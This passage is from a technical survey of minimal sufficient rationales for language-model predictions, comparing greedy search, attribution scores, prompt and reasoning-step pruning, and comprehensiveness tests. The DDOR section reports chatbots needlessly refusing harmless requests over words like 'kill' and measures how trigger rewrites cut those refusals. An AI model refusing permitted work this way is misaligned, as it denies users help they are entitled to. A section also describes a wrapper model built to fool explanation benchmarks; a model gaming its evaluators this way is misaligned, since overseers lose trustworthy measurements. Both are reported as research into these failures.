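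But the duality can't shorten a long list of rationales. In the majority text with ten ones, any two ones form a minimal contrastive set under robust sufficiency, so 45 pairs determine the ten rationales. If all 17 bits are ones, any nine of them form a minimal contrastive set, so there are 24,310 minimal contrastive sets and the same number of rationales.

### Learning to find the whole family

Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to produce every subset-minimal sufficient set, which they call a minimal witness. The network proposes sets, a verifier reports only whether each one is sufficient, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to earn more reward. If every sufficient set earns the same reward, the network learns to propose large sets full of unnecessary elements. If larger sets are also penalised, it learns to propose the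 smallest witness and neglects the others. Tsui and colleagues prove that, with three or more elements, no reward based on each proposal alone can lead the network to produce exactly the minimal witnesses for every monotone criterion.

Their method therefore scores proposals in groups. Under a monotone criterion, a sufficient set certifies that all its supersets are sufficient too. Each proposal earns credit for the sets that it alone certifies. Suppose a group for "Tastes good, refreshing" contains the two minimum rationales and the full review. The full review earns nothing, because either pair already certifies it. Each pair earns credit only for itself. If the group contained the same pair twice, neither copy would earn anything, which encourages the network to find different witnesses.

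Tsui and colleagues tested the method on logical formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18.1 minimal witnesses each. The method found an average of 12.1 (67%), while the best of the other learning methods found 4.3 and a standard method with a size penalty found 1.3. Formulas this small don't need a trained network, since 14 variables have only 16,384 subsets. In one experiment, training took 36,864 verifier calls per formula, more than twice as many as testing every subset. Small formulas are useful for evaluation because the full set of minimal witnesses is available for comparison.

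Training a network to find language-model rationales makes more sense if it can then handle new inputs, because every predicted token has its own family of rationales and retraining for each one would take far too long. In a second experiment, the sets were combinations of 14 reaction conditions that could be changed to reach a target yield. A single network found 48% of the minimal witnesses for pairs of chemicals absent from its training data, compared with 67% for networks trained separately for each pair.

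The credit rule assumes monotonicity, which the top-token criterion lacks. Tsui and colleagues describe a fix that counts a set as sufficient if any of its subsets is. This makes the criterion monotone without changing the subset-minimal sets. In the four-token example, {1,2,3} would then count as sufficient because it contains {1,2}, and the hitting-set method would find all three subset-minimal rationales. However, testing one set can require searching all its subsets.

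In their language-model experiment, Tsui and colleagues used the unrepaired criterion and counted irreducible sets, some of which may contain smaller sufficient sets. They searched the 476 internal components of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, rather than input tokens, for sets that keep the model's next-token probabilities close to the original. Across ten subjects from a multiple-choice exam, the method found an average of 8.9 irreducible sets per subject. For one subject it found 14 sets, which together used 189 different components, only seven of which appeared in all 14.

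## What experiments have found

Vafa and colleagues tested greedy rationalization on prompts they wrote to contain one clue and one irrelevant sentence, so that they knew in advance which words were useful for the prediction. In one prompt, the narrator lands in Japan, changes some money and falls asleep. A sentence in brackets about a bad dream follows, and the prompt ends with "I was staying in the capital,". GPT-2 continues with "Tokyo". The clue is "Japan", and the sentence in brackets is irrelevant.

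Other templates used word pairs such as a country and its currency, or an adjective and its comparative. Vafa and colleagues kept a prompt only if GPT-2 completed the pair correctly and predicted the same word without the distractor, which left 175. They ran the tests in 2021 on GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on incomplete texts.

One experiment compared greedy search with six ways of ranking tokens. Three use gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to small changes in a token's embedding, and three use attention weights. Tokens were added from the top of each ranking until GPT-2 predicted the target. All the rationales are therefore sufficient, but their lengths differ widely.

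| Method | Average tokens | Ratio to minimum | Rationales with no distractor tokens | Average tokens without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43% | 13.1 |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2% | 19.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 13% | 20.1 |
| Gradient norms | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6% | 24.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 0% | 34.9 |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 7.1 | 12% | 38.4 |
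| Gradient × embedding | 38.0 | 7.4 | 1% | 41.1 |

Greedy rationales were less than half as long as those from the best ranking. The Japan prompt has about 42 tokens, so a 38-token rationale is nearly the whole prompt. Rankings produce long rationales because including a useful token that is ranked low means including every token ranked above it.

The 1.2 ratio of greedy to minimum rationale length comes from only 40 prompts. Vafa and colleagues ran exhaustive search on 50 randomly chosen prompts and used the 40 for which it finished, all with a minimum rationale of six tokens or fewer. The other ten presumably needed at least seven. Greedy search has more rounds in which to go wrong when the rationale is longer, so the ratio may be higher for harder prompts.

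Every method included the clue in at least 99% of its rationales. This is a weak test for rationales that have to be sufficient, because nothing else in the prompt points to Tokyo. Avoiding the distractor is harder because it makes up nearly half of the Japan prompt. If six tokens were picked at random to accompany the last token, all six would avoid the distractor less than 2% of the time. Greedy rationales avoided it 43% of the time, so probably not just because they are short.

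Still, most greedy rationales contained at least one token from a sentence GPT-2 didn't need. A minimum rationale could too, since the definition doesn't distinguish relevant sentences from irrelevant ones.

Fine-tuning shortened the greedy rationales by 46% but the others by only 4% to 26%, probably because greedy search chooses every token by running the model on short fragments, which the original GPT-2 handles badly. The rankings use fragments only to decide when to stop. Even without fine-tuning, greedy search produced the shortest rationales, and 30% of them avoided the distractor.

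### Comparison with people's choices

Vafa and colleagues also collected rationales from people. They used Lambada, a set of story passages whose final word readers can guess reliably only if they see the wider context as well as the last few words. One volunteer, the selector, read a whole passage and ranked 15 words by how much they would help someone guess the final word. The word just before the final word always came first.

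Another volunteer, the predictor, received the words one at a time in that order and guessed the target word after each. The predictor could see how far apart the words were in the passage but never learned whether a guess was right. The human rationale consists of the words revealed before the first correct guess, with synonyms counted as correct. For example, one passage ends with "One that you won't be able to", and the target, "refuse", is much easier to guess with the word "proposition" from the sentence before.

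The volunteers annotated 107 passages, none of which contained the target earlier. A second set of volunteers repeated the task for 15% of the passages. Their agreement with the first set, measured by Cohen's kappa, was .63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Human rationales averaged 6.0 words, while greedy rationales for GPT-2 averaged 17.9 tokens. Some words consist of several tokens, so the real gap is a little smaller. To compare the contents, Vafa and colleagues calculated the F1 score. For a human rationale $H$ and a model rationale $S$,

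$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|H \cap S|}{|H| + |S|} ,$$

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Greedy rationales scored .35, all-layer attention .28, and the other rankings between .19 and .25. Length limits this score. An 18-token rationale that includes all six tokens of a human one still gets only .5.

The ranking of methods changes if each one stops after five tokens. All-layer attention then overlaps with the human choices more than greedy search does. However, its first five tokens are usually not enough to make GPT-2 predict the target, and it needs 48.7 tokens on average to do so.

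The difference between 6.0 and 17.9 doesn't show that GPT-2 needs three times as much evidence as a person. Greedy search can return more tokens than necessary, and the human rationales may not be minimal either, because the predictor had to take the words in the selector's order. Vafa and colleagues also used all 107 passages. If GPT-2 failed to rank the target first on some of them even with the full text, the search would have added most of the words in those passages and raised the average.

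### Translation

A translation model predicts each English word from the German source sentence and the English words so far, so a rationale can include tokens from both. Vafa and colleagues joined 500 random pairs of German sentences and joined the model's translations in the same way. The model had translated each sentence separately, so a rationale for a word in one translation shouldn't need anything from the other sentence. They counted each token in a rationale that came from the wrong sentence as a crossover.

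Among the German tokens, greedy rationales had 0.12 crossovers on average, compared with 0.40 for gradient norms, the best of the ranking methods. But 9% of greedy rationales had at least one such crossover, compared with 6% of gradient-norm rationales. The gradient-norm rationales that crossed over therefore included about seven wrong tokens on average, while the greedy ones included one or two. Among the English tokens, greedy search was better on both measures, with 0.12 crossovers on average and 2% of rationales affected, compared with 0.44 and 6% for gradient norms.

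They then compared rationales with 500 alignments in which people had marked the German words that correspond to each English word. Greedy rationales averaged 4.9 source tokens, and the others averaged 10.2 to 13.2. The alignment error rate (lower is better) was .78 for greedy search and at least .82 for the rankings. These are poor scores for an alignment method. This isn't surprising, because to predict a word a model may need a verb or a subject that an annotator would not align with it.

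The first source token selected by all-layer attention matched the human alignment 66% of the time, compared with 64% for greedy search. As with Lambada, the main advantage of greedy search was that it needed fewer further tokens. The paper also gives overlap scores, but these are hard to interpret. Greedy search has an intersection-over-union of .40 and an F1 of .24, but F1 can't be lower than intersection-over-union for the same pair of sets, so the averages must cover different things.

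### The 2021 test at equal length

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, repeated the distractor test with a different rule for rationale length. They ran greedy search first, then gave every other method as many tokens as greedy search had selected for that prompt. They used a 354-million-parameter GPT-2, about half the size of the one in the 2021 test.

Their own method gives each token an importance score. It repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the context with words proposed by RoBERTa and measures the change in the target's probability. If the probability falls, the replaced tokens' scores go up, and if it rises, they go down. The process stops when the target remains among the model's top three predictions without the 70% of tokens that score lowest. This stopping rule is a loose sufficiency test, but the method outputs a ranking of tokens rather than a subset.

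| Method | Rationales with the clue | Rationales with no distractor tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 100% | 67% |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 99% | 50% |
| Attention, all layers | 94% | 71% |
| Zhao and Shan's method | 93% | 71% |
| Attention, last layer | 90% | 75% |
| Attention rollout | 36% | 93% |
| Input × gradient | 47% | 47% |

In the 2021 comparison, greedy search avoided the distractor far more often than any other method. When rationales were the same length, four other methods avoided it more often than greedy search did. Much of greedy search's earlier advantage therefore came from the length of the other methods' rationales, since those methods kept adding tokens until the rationale was sufficient. Zhao and Shan acknowledge that their rule for matching lengths may favour greedy search, because greedy search sets the lengths.

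No method beat greedy search on both measures, though. Attention rollout avoided the distractor in 93% of cases but missed the clue in 64%, and without "Japan" the model is unlikely to predict "Tokyo". Zhao and Shan did not test whether the shortened rationales were sufficient. Many probably weren't sufficient, because in the 2021 test the attention and gradient rankings needed at least twice as many tokens as greedy search to reproduce the prediction. Greedy search is better at finding a few tokens that preserve the prediction, but several rankings are about as good at putting relevant words near the top.

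In their main comparison, Zhao and Shan tested seven scoring methods on three tasks and six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. They left out greedy search because it needs a fine-tuned model, whose reasoning may differ from the original's. Their method did best in more than half of the cases and was the only one that consistently beat random scores. However, the comparison used a kind of test that favours methods that give higher scores overall, a bias that Huang and Chan later corrected.

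### How often recent text is enough

Vakilian and colleagues studied the restricted problem, in which a rationale has to be an unbroken run at the end of the context. This problem is easy enough to solve for many thousands of predictions. They took 100 documents from each of six collections, including news articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, and sampled 100 positions from each document. The predictions came from Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

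For each prediction, the search tried a run of 32 tokens, then longer ones in steps of 16 tokens for short documents and 64 for long ones, and stopped at the first that was enough. In long documents, 96 tokens were usually enough, which means that one of the first two runs, of 32 and 96 tokens, usually succeeded. Because no run was shorter than 32 tokens, a prediction that needed only three words would still count as needing 32 tokens.

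In short documents, predictions became roughly four to six times rarer with each doubling of the required length, and in long documents about three to four times rarer. Vakilian and colleagues found similar patterns in other languages and in mathematical and medical texts.

This average and the 17.9 tokens that greedy search needed on Lambada are for different kinds of predictions, so they may not conflict, even though greedy search could choose tokens from anywhere in the passage. Lambada contains only final words that are hard to guess from nearby text. Vakilian and colleagues sampled ordinary positions and kept only those where the model was right and confident. Many of these are easy predictions, such as the second half of a word or a predictable "of". Because both sets were selected by difficulty or confidence, neither average describes a typical prediction.

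The minority of predictions that need distant text can matter most to a reader. Vakilian and colleagues studied story questions with one- or two-word answers, usually a character or a place. They compared each token's probability after the full text with its probability after the last 32 tokens alone. More than half of the answer tokens gained at least .05 to .07 in probability from the full text, while fewer than 5% of other tokens did. When they raised the probabilities of tokens with such gains, Llama 3's average F1 score (overlap with the correct answers) on these stories rose from 24.0 to 32.0 out of 100.

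The same comparison could save work in a search for rationales. Vakilian and colleagues ran the model one extra time, on only the last 32 tokens, and measured how far the whole output distribution shifted. A simple cut-off on this shift identified 80–90% of the predictions that needed longer context and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the others. For a prediction that isn't flagged, a search could start with the last 32 tokens and ignore the rest of a 7,000-token document.

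### Reasoning steps

Dividing a context into larger units leaves fewer candidates to test. Chowdhury and Manocha used greedy deletion on solutions that four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote for problems in arithmetic, competition mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. These solutions had about ten steps on average, compared with hundreds of tokens.

The average removal was 46%, but the amount varied widely. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-5's solutions shrank from 9.8 steps to 3.8, and the answer stayed the same in 96% of cases. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the solutions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shrank from 10.2 steps to 6.7, and the answer stayed the same in only 77% of cases.

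When Chowdhury and Manocha removed about 40% of the steps in a solution, greedy deletion preserved the answer in 84% of cases and random deletion in 57%. A model given another model's shortened solution reached the original answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the full solution and 64% for a random selection of steps of the same length. This is evidence that the retained steps carry information many models can use, not only wording that suits the model that wrote them.

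Under the stricter distribution-preserving criterion, the share of steps removed fell to 39% with a limit of .10 and 34% with a limit of .05. Asking the models to be concise also reduced the share, to 32%, because their full solutions were already shorter.

Greedy deletion preserved the answer in only 86% of cases, but it should have done so in all of them. It is supposed to remove a step only if the answer stays the same, and Chowdhury and Manocha prove that the final subset must then be sufficient. They don't explain the gap. The models' answers may vary between runs, so that a subset that passed during the search failed when they tested it again. The rate was lowest, at 69%, on hard problems, where answers are probably least stable. But the gap would also make sense if the search and the final test checked answers differently.

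About one in seven of the shortened solutions is not sufficient by the paper's definition. The 46% average appears to include them, so it may overstate how much one can remove without changing the answer. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. In one comparison, greedy deletion keeps 50% of the steps and removes 47%.

The examples also cast doubt on whether the cores are minimal. One problem gives $a + b = 10$ and $ab = 21$ and asks for $a^2 + b^2$. The core has three of the original six steps: an algebraic identity, a substitution and the line that calculates the answer, 58. That line contains the answer, so it should be enough by itself. GPT-5 could also solve such a problem without any written steps, in which case the minimum core would be empty. The three steps make a good short explanation for a person, but they are unlikely to be the smallest subset that preserves the answer.

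### Examples in a prompt

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a few-shot prompt, which teaches a model a task through worked examples. The examples showed how to turn requests for Python code into numbered requirements and a logical formula that combines them. They used ddmin, the block-deletion algorithm from software testing, to look for a shorter prompt that produced the same formulas for two test inputs. They accepted a reduction only if it passed twice.

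One experiment shortened a 1,749-character prompt for six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. On average, it removed 65.3% of the characters. The share ranged from 38% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87% for Llama-3.3-70B, whose shortened examples had about 29 tokens. Labels such as "P1" and "C4" remained relatively often. Notes about how one example related to the next were the least useful part, and 73% of their text was removed.

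A shortened prompt that passed twice could still give unstable results. Alfageeh and colleagues ran each model ten more times on its own shortened prompt. At a temperature of 0, where a model always picks its top token, four of the six models reproduced the original output every time. Mistral-Small-24B produced one of the required formulas in only one of its ten runs. This makes unstable outputs a more credible explanation for the missing 14% in the reasoning experiment, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

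Larger models tolerated more deletion, by about 4.3 percentage points for every 10 billion parameters, though this trend is based on six models and one prompt. Alfageeh and colleagues also report that a model's "family" explains 91% of the variation, compared with 54% for size. But each of their six families contains only one model, so the 91% mostly reflects the similarity between two runs of the same model.

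The shortened prompts transferred between models less well than the reasoning steps did. Of the 30 transfers from one model to another at a temperature of 0, 22 produced usable output and eight matched the original output in full. The prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B worked for none of the other five models. The shortest prompts tended to transfer worst, which suggests that a minimal prompt can depend on behaviour specific to one model.

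These rationales are at best irreducible, not necessarily the smallest possible, so a different deletion order might have left Mistral-Small-24B with much less than 62% of the text. The differences between models therefore reflect both how much text each model needs and where its search happened to stop.

### Phrases that trigger refusals

In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied delta debugging to chatbots that refuse harmless requests. One example is "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", a question about stopping a program. The search reduces it to "kill", and the model still refuses. The shortened prompt only has to produce a refusal, in any wording, so this sufficiency test is much less strict than one that requires the same next token.

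Zhou and colleagues define a trigger as an irreducible phrase that causes a refusal on its own, so the same request could contain a shorter trigger that the search missed. A refusal of the single word "kill" might also have a different cause from the refusal of the full question, since one alarming word without a request gives a model little context.

Researchers have tested triggers, phrases that are sufficient on their own to make a model refuse, by rewriting only the trigger in the full prompt. When they replaced "kill" with "terminate", for example, the model answered the question. Across six models, such rewrites reduced needless refusals on existing test sets by 69% on average. Some of the remaining refusals may have had more than one trigger, so rewriting one left another in place.

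On OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that look harmful, rewriting the whole prompt fixed more refusals than targeted repair, but targeted repair stayed closer to the original meaning. On XSTest, a smaller handwritten set, targeted repair did better on both measures. Zhou and colleagues also combined trigger phrases into new harmless requests, such as one for misleading stories and convincing hoaxes for a magic show. The models refused these more often than the requests in existing test sets, which is further evidence that the phrases contribute to refusals outside the prompts they came from.

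### Source sentences and scores

When a chatbot answers from documents, users often want to know which sentences support the answer. To estimate this, *ContextCite* removes random sets of sentences, measures how the probability of the answer changes, and fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. A user can then read the sentences with the highest weights, but the method does not test whether the top few alone would produce the same answer.

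In the four-token example, an ordinary linear model fitted to the probabilities of all 16 subsets gives the largest weights to tokens 2 and 3, the same insufficient pair that Shapley values rank highest. *ContextCite* fits a sparse model on a different scale, but it also adds up separate weights, so it can also give the largest weights to an insufficient set.

SelfCite, the method of Chuang and colleagues, comes closer to a sufficiency test because it evaluates whole sets of sentences. To the Prob-Hold score for a statement $r$ and its cited sentences $E$, it adds Prob-Drop, which measures how much the statement's probability falls without those sentences:

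$$\big[\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)\big] + \big[\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)\big] = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

The full context $C$ cancels out of the total, so a high total doesn't guarantee that the cited sentences preserve the original probability. The total also doesn't reward brevity. Citing every sentence gives a Prob-Hold of zero and leaves no context for the second term, which often produces a very high score. Chuang and colleagues use the score to choose among citations a model has already proposed and to train the model to propose better ones, but they don't search for the smallest set.

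Only the exhaustive search on GPT-2 solved the unrestricted minimum-subset problem, and only for 40 prompts. The other methods return sufficient subsets without guaranteeing that they are the smallest, solve a restricted version of the problem, or produce scores.

| Study or method | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues, exhaustive search | tokens | minimum rationale |
| Vafa and colleagues, greedy search | tokens | sufficient subset, possibly too long |
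| Vakilian and colleagues | unbroken run of recent tokens | shortest sufficient run among the lengths tested |
| Chowdhury and Manocha | reasoning steps | irreducible subset in theory, sufficient in 86% of cases |
| Alfageeh and colleagues | parts of a prompt | irreducible prompt, if outputs are stable |
| Zhou and colleagues | phrases | irreducible trigger |
| Zhao and Shan | tokens | importance scores |
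| *ContextCite* | source sentences | importance scores |
| Chuang and colleagues | source sentences | best-scoring citation among those proposed |

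## What a minimal rationale explains and what it leaves out

Offering a rationale as an explanation involves an argument with two inferences:

1. Given only the subset, the model predicts the same token as it does given the full context.
2. So the subset holds enough information for the model to make that prediction.
3. So the subset is why the model made that prediction from the full context.

Running the model on the subset settles the first claim. The second then follows almost by definition, as long as "enough information" means enough for this model under the chosen treatment of omitted tokens. Vafa and colleagues make a claim close to the second when they write that such a subset "contains explanatory power on its own". The third claim is about how the model processed the full context, which running it on the subset can't establish.

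A made-up sentiment program shows how the last inference can fail. It classifies any text of more than three words by its first word, and any shorter text by its last. It labels the review "Dreadful plot, and the acting was awful" negative because of "Dreadful". Given only "awful", it also predicts "negative", so "awful" is a minimum rationale (assuming the program doesn't label an empty text negative). But "awful" had no effect on the original prediction, which would have been the same with "superb" in its place. "Dreadful" is an equally small rationale, but the definition doesn't favour it over "awful".

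A token omitted from a minimal rationale can also matter in the full context. In the four-token example, token 4 matters there even though {1,2} is sufficient without it.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately built a model that treats fragments differently from full texts. They wrapped a BERT classifier with a second network, trained to distinguish full texts, the words that an explanation method had highlighted, and texts with those words removed. Full texts went to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. When the second network detected highlighted words alone, the wrapper gave the matching label total confidence. On film reviews, average confidence given only the highlighted words rose from 85.8% to 100%. There is no reason to think GPT-2 contains anything like this wrapper, but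 the experiment shows that two models can make the same predictions on ordinary texts and still differ on fragments.

### Reducing a question to "did"

The best-known examples of strange fragments come from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. They estimated importance from gradients and used a beam search to find the shortest results. They tested models that answer questions about paragraphs or images, deleting words only from the question, and models that judge the logical relation between two sentences, deleting words only from the second.

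For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly picked out "Colorado Springs experiments" from the paragraph with a confidence of .78. Input reduction left only the word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of .91. On average, questions about paragraphs shrank to 2.3 words and the second sentences to 1.5. On questions about paragraphs, people given the reduced versions had an F1 score of 32, compared with 81 for people given the originals. On questions about images, their accuracy was 41%, compared with 76%.

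Vafa and colleagues distinguish their work from such methods, which they say do not aim to form sufficient explanations. But the reduced questions preserve the prediction, so they pass a deletion-based sufficiency test, and a search for minimum rationales could return the same fragments. The word "did", though, is sufficient only together with the paragraph, which contains the answer.

The result could mean that the explanation is faulty. "Did" doesn't show a person why the model chose that answer, and high confidence on such an input is itself a mistake. Feng and colleagues compare the fragments to "rubbish examples", such as images of pure noise that a classifier labels confidently. They attribute the result to overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to assign low confidence to inputs that support no answer.

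The explanation could also be correct and the model flawed. Another question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", about a paragraph that gives separate practice sites for the Broncos and the Panthers. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first, so a person could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with about .9 confidence. Feng and colleagues call this "not a failure of the interpretation method but of the model itself".

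Both readings can be right, at different stages of a reduction. Without "Broncos", the question is still almost normal, so the unchanged answer is fairly good evidence that the model did not need the team's name. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the full question would test this directly. A question reduced to "did" is so unlike a real one that the model's answer is poor evidence of how it handles the original.

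Even so, odd fragments aren't always specific to one network. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentences from the sentence-pair task to a network with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This is probably partly due to the dataset, since other researchers had found that the label can often be predicted from the second sentence alone. A fragment that looks like nonsense can therefore reveal a statistical shortcut in the data.

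Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on complete inputs barely changed, but the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. One that had been reduced to "did" became "spend Astor money on ?". Two models can thus be about equally accurate on full texts and have very different rationales. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs didn't have this effect. This is some reason to doubt that Vafa and colleagues' training on random subsets removes every misleading fragment, although they train the model to predict the right token rather than to be uncertain.

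Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, also attribute meaningless-looking sufficient subsets to the model. On tasks such as finding code that matches a description, they found that models performed well on subsets that looked meaningless to people. However, they trained the models on these subsets, so the models could have learned cues that a model trained on full inputs would ignore. The result shows that the subsets contain usable signals, but not that the original models relied on them.

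### When the choice of words gives away the answer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) identify a different problem, called encoding. It affects systems in which one network selects part of the input while another learns to predict the label from that selection.

Suppose all reviews have four words, like "The film was dreadful" and "The film was great", and the selector may keep one. It could keep the last word, which contains the evidence. But it could also process the whole review, then keep "The" if the review is positive and "film" if it is negative. The predictor would learn that a visible first word means "positive" and a visible second word means "negative". It would always be right, even though neither word is itself evidence of sentiment. If length is penalised, the selector could use a shorter code, keeping nothing for positive reviews and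 one word for negative ones.

Jethani and colleagues found this behaviour in L2X, an existing method. When limited to one pixel per image of a handwritten digit, L2X still classified 96% of the images correctly, although the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. They also prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a length penalty keeps at most one feature.

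A language model has many more possible outputs than context positions, so a single position can't identify every output, but a combination of a few positions can. A context of 100 tokens has 166,751 subsets of three tokens or fewer, which is enough to assign a different subset to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

Such systems can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test shows a high level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, cardiac imaging is the most useful evidence. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can keep the cardiac imaging in the first case and the X-ray in the second, and never keep troponin, because the predictor can infer the troponin level from which scan it receives.

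Greedy rationalization also uses the answer to choose words, since it looks for tokens that raise the target's probability. But it can't use a code of this kind, because the model is fixed and has had no chance to learn one. Keeping "film" would work only if the word by itself made the model predict "negative". Fine-tuning on random subsets doesn't teach the model a code either, because the choice of tokens doesn't depend on the answer.

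The choice of what to keep still reveals some information. In the majority language, a single bit is enough under the top-token criterion, and greedy search with a compatible model always keeps a bit that matches the answer. Someone who knows how the search works can therefore infer the answer with certainty from that bit, although its value alone gives the answer a probability of only .598. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in terms of this kind of predictive power beyond what an explanation's values provide. For an input with ten ones and seven zeros, the rationale is a single 1 and omits the seven zeros that count against the answer. The search guarantees that the rationale agrees with the prediction, so their agreement isn't evidence that this bit was especially important.

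Encoding is hard to test for. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that an evaluator trained on the selected inputs can also learn the code. Jethani and colleagues instead train their evaluator on random subsets, which contain no code. Hsia and colleagues found ways around this test. One uses only the label from the classifier and keeps the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. Given 20 of these words, the evaluator was right 89% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. The words are evidence for the label, but the method doesn't check whether the classifier used them.

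Another of their methods tries words on the evaluator and keeps one that produces the desired label. Greedy rationalization closely resembles this, but it runs the model it is explaining, so its result is at least a fact about that model.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) adds another safeguard by measuring how well the omitted features predict the label. If the selector keeps only "film" from a review, "dreadful" is still among the remaining words. If those words predict the label accurately, the selector has left out the evidence.

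### What happens without the rationale

Testing the rest of the text shows whether a rationale is necessary, meaning that the prediction changes without it. Comprehensiveness is a graded version of this test. It measures how much confidence the model loses when the rationale is removed from the full context:

$$\text{Comp}(S) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid y_{\bar S}) ,$$

where $\bar S$ contains the context tokens outside $S$. In the four-token example, the full context gives the target a probability of .90, and the pairs have these scores:

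| Pair | Target's probability given the pair | Target's probability given the other two tokens | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | .60 | .45 | .45 |
| {1,3} | .42 | .52 | .38 |
| {1,4} | .30 | .41 | .49 |
| {2,3} | .41 | .30 | .60 |
| {2,4} | .52 | .42 | .48 |
| {3,4} | .45 | .60 | .30 |

The pair with the highest comprehensiveness, {2,3}, is insufficient. Both minimum rationales, {1,2} and {2,4}, are necessary in the sense that the two tokens left out of each don't give the target a probability of .5. But those tokens still give it more than .4, so the rationales omit a good deal of evidence.

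*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proposes combining the two aims. Under a limit on size, the method minimises

$$\alpha\,\big|p(S) - p(\text{full})\big| + (1-\alpha)\,\big|p(\bar S) - p(\emptyset)\big| ,$$

where $p(\cdot)$ is the target's probability given those tokens and $\emptyset$ is the empty set. The first term is small if the subset alone gives nearly the original output. The second is small if removing the subset leaves the model with little more than it has without any tokens. With a limit of two tokens, the solution in this example is {1,2} when α is above about .44 and {2,3} when it is lower. Someone has to choose α, and no value is right for every purpose.

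Repetition makes short rationales less comprehensive. If a minimum rationale keeps one of several equivalent mentions of a name, deleting that mention from the full text doesn't change the prediction. Film reviews seem to contain much of this redundancy. In the experiment by Hsia and colleagues, the highlighted words made up 10% of each review and gave an average confidence of 85.8% on their own. The other 90% still gave 77.7%.

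Comprehensiveness also depends on how the model responds to altered text. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper reduced that 77.7% to 1.6%, which greatly improved the comprehensiveness scores without changing any explanations. With the wrapper, even randomly highlighted words scored better than the words standard methods chose without it.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoided gaps by rewriting the highlighted words. They tested the chat version of Gemma-2b, Google's small language model, on sentences from film reviews. They classed an altered sentence as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. When they erased the highlighted words, 20% to 81% of the sentences were out of distribution, depending on how they chose the words. When a second language model replaced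 the words with fluent text, at most 11% were.

In this test, the second model tries to reverse the prediction, and a highlighting method scores better if this requires changing fewer words. On a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task, the best methods required changing about a third of the words, compared with about 45% when the words were chosen at random. But rewriting adds new evidence as well as removing the old. If changing "awful" to "superb" reverses a prediction, the model responds to the change, but it might have made the original prediction without "awful".

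### Why this token rather than another

A rationale for a next-token prediction has to make the target more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. Often it is more useful to ask why the model preferred the target to one particular alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Their analysis suggests that "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favours "barking" over "walking". Ordinary importance scores often give the most weight to the last token, "from", which helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking".

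One of their methods removes a token $i$ and compares the effect on the target $y_t$ with the effect on the alternative, or foil, $y_f$:

$$\big[p(y_t \mid x) - p(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[p(y_f \mid x) - p(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big] .$$

Suppose removing "dog" lowers the probability of "barking" from .30 to .05 and raises that of "crying" from .02 to .10. The contrastive score for "dog" is .25 + .08 = .33. Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on sentences where grammar determines which word is relevant. For example, "teenagers" is the reason to write "themselves" instead of "herself". Overall, contrastive scores identified the relevant words better than ordinary scores did for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model.

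The subset problem can be made contrastive by changing its constraint to

$$p(y_t \mid y_S) > p(y_f \mid y_S) .$$

Any subset that makes "barking" the most probable token also makes it more probable than "crying", so the smallest contrastive rationale is never larger than the ordinary minimum rationale. It is empty if "barking" is more probable than "crying" without any of the optional tokens. Like the ordinary rationale, it identifies words that are enough to produce an outcome, whereas Yin and Neubig's score measures the effect of removing a word from the full text.

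### Sufficiency as a score

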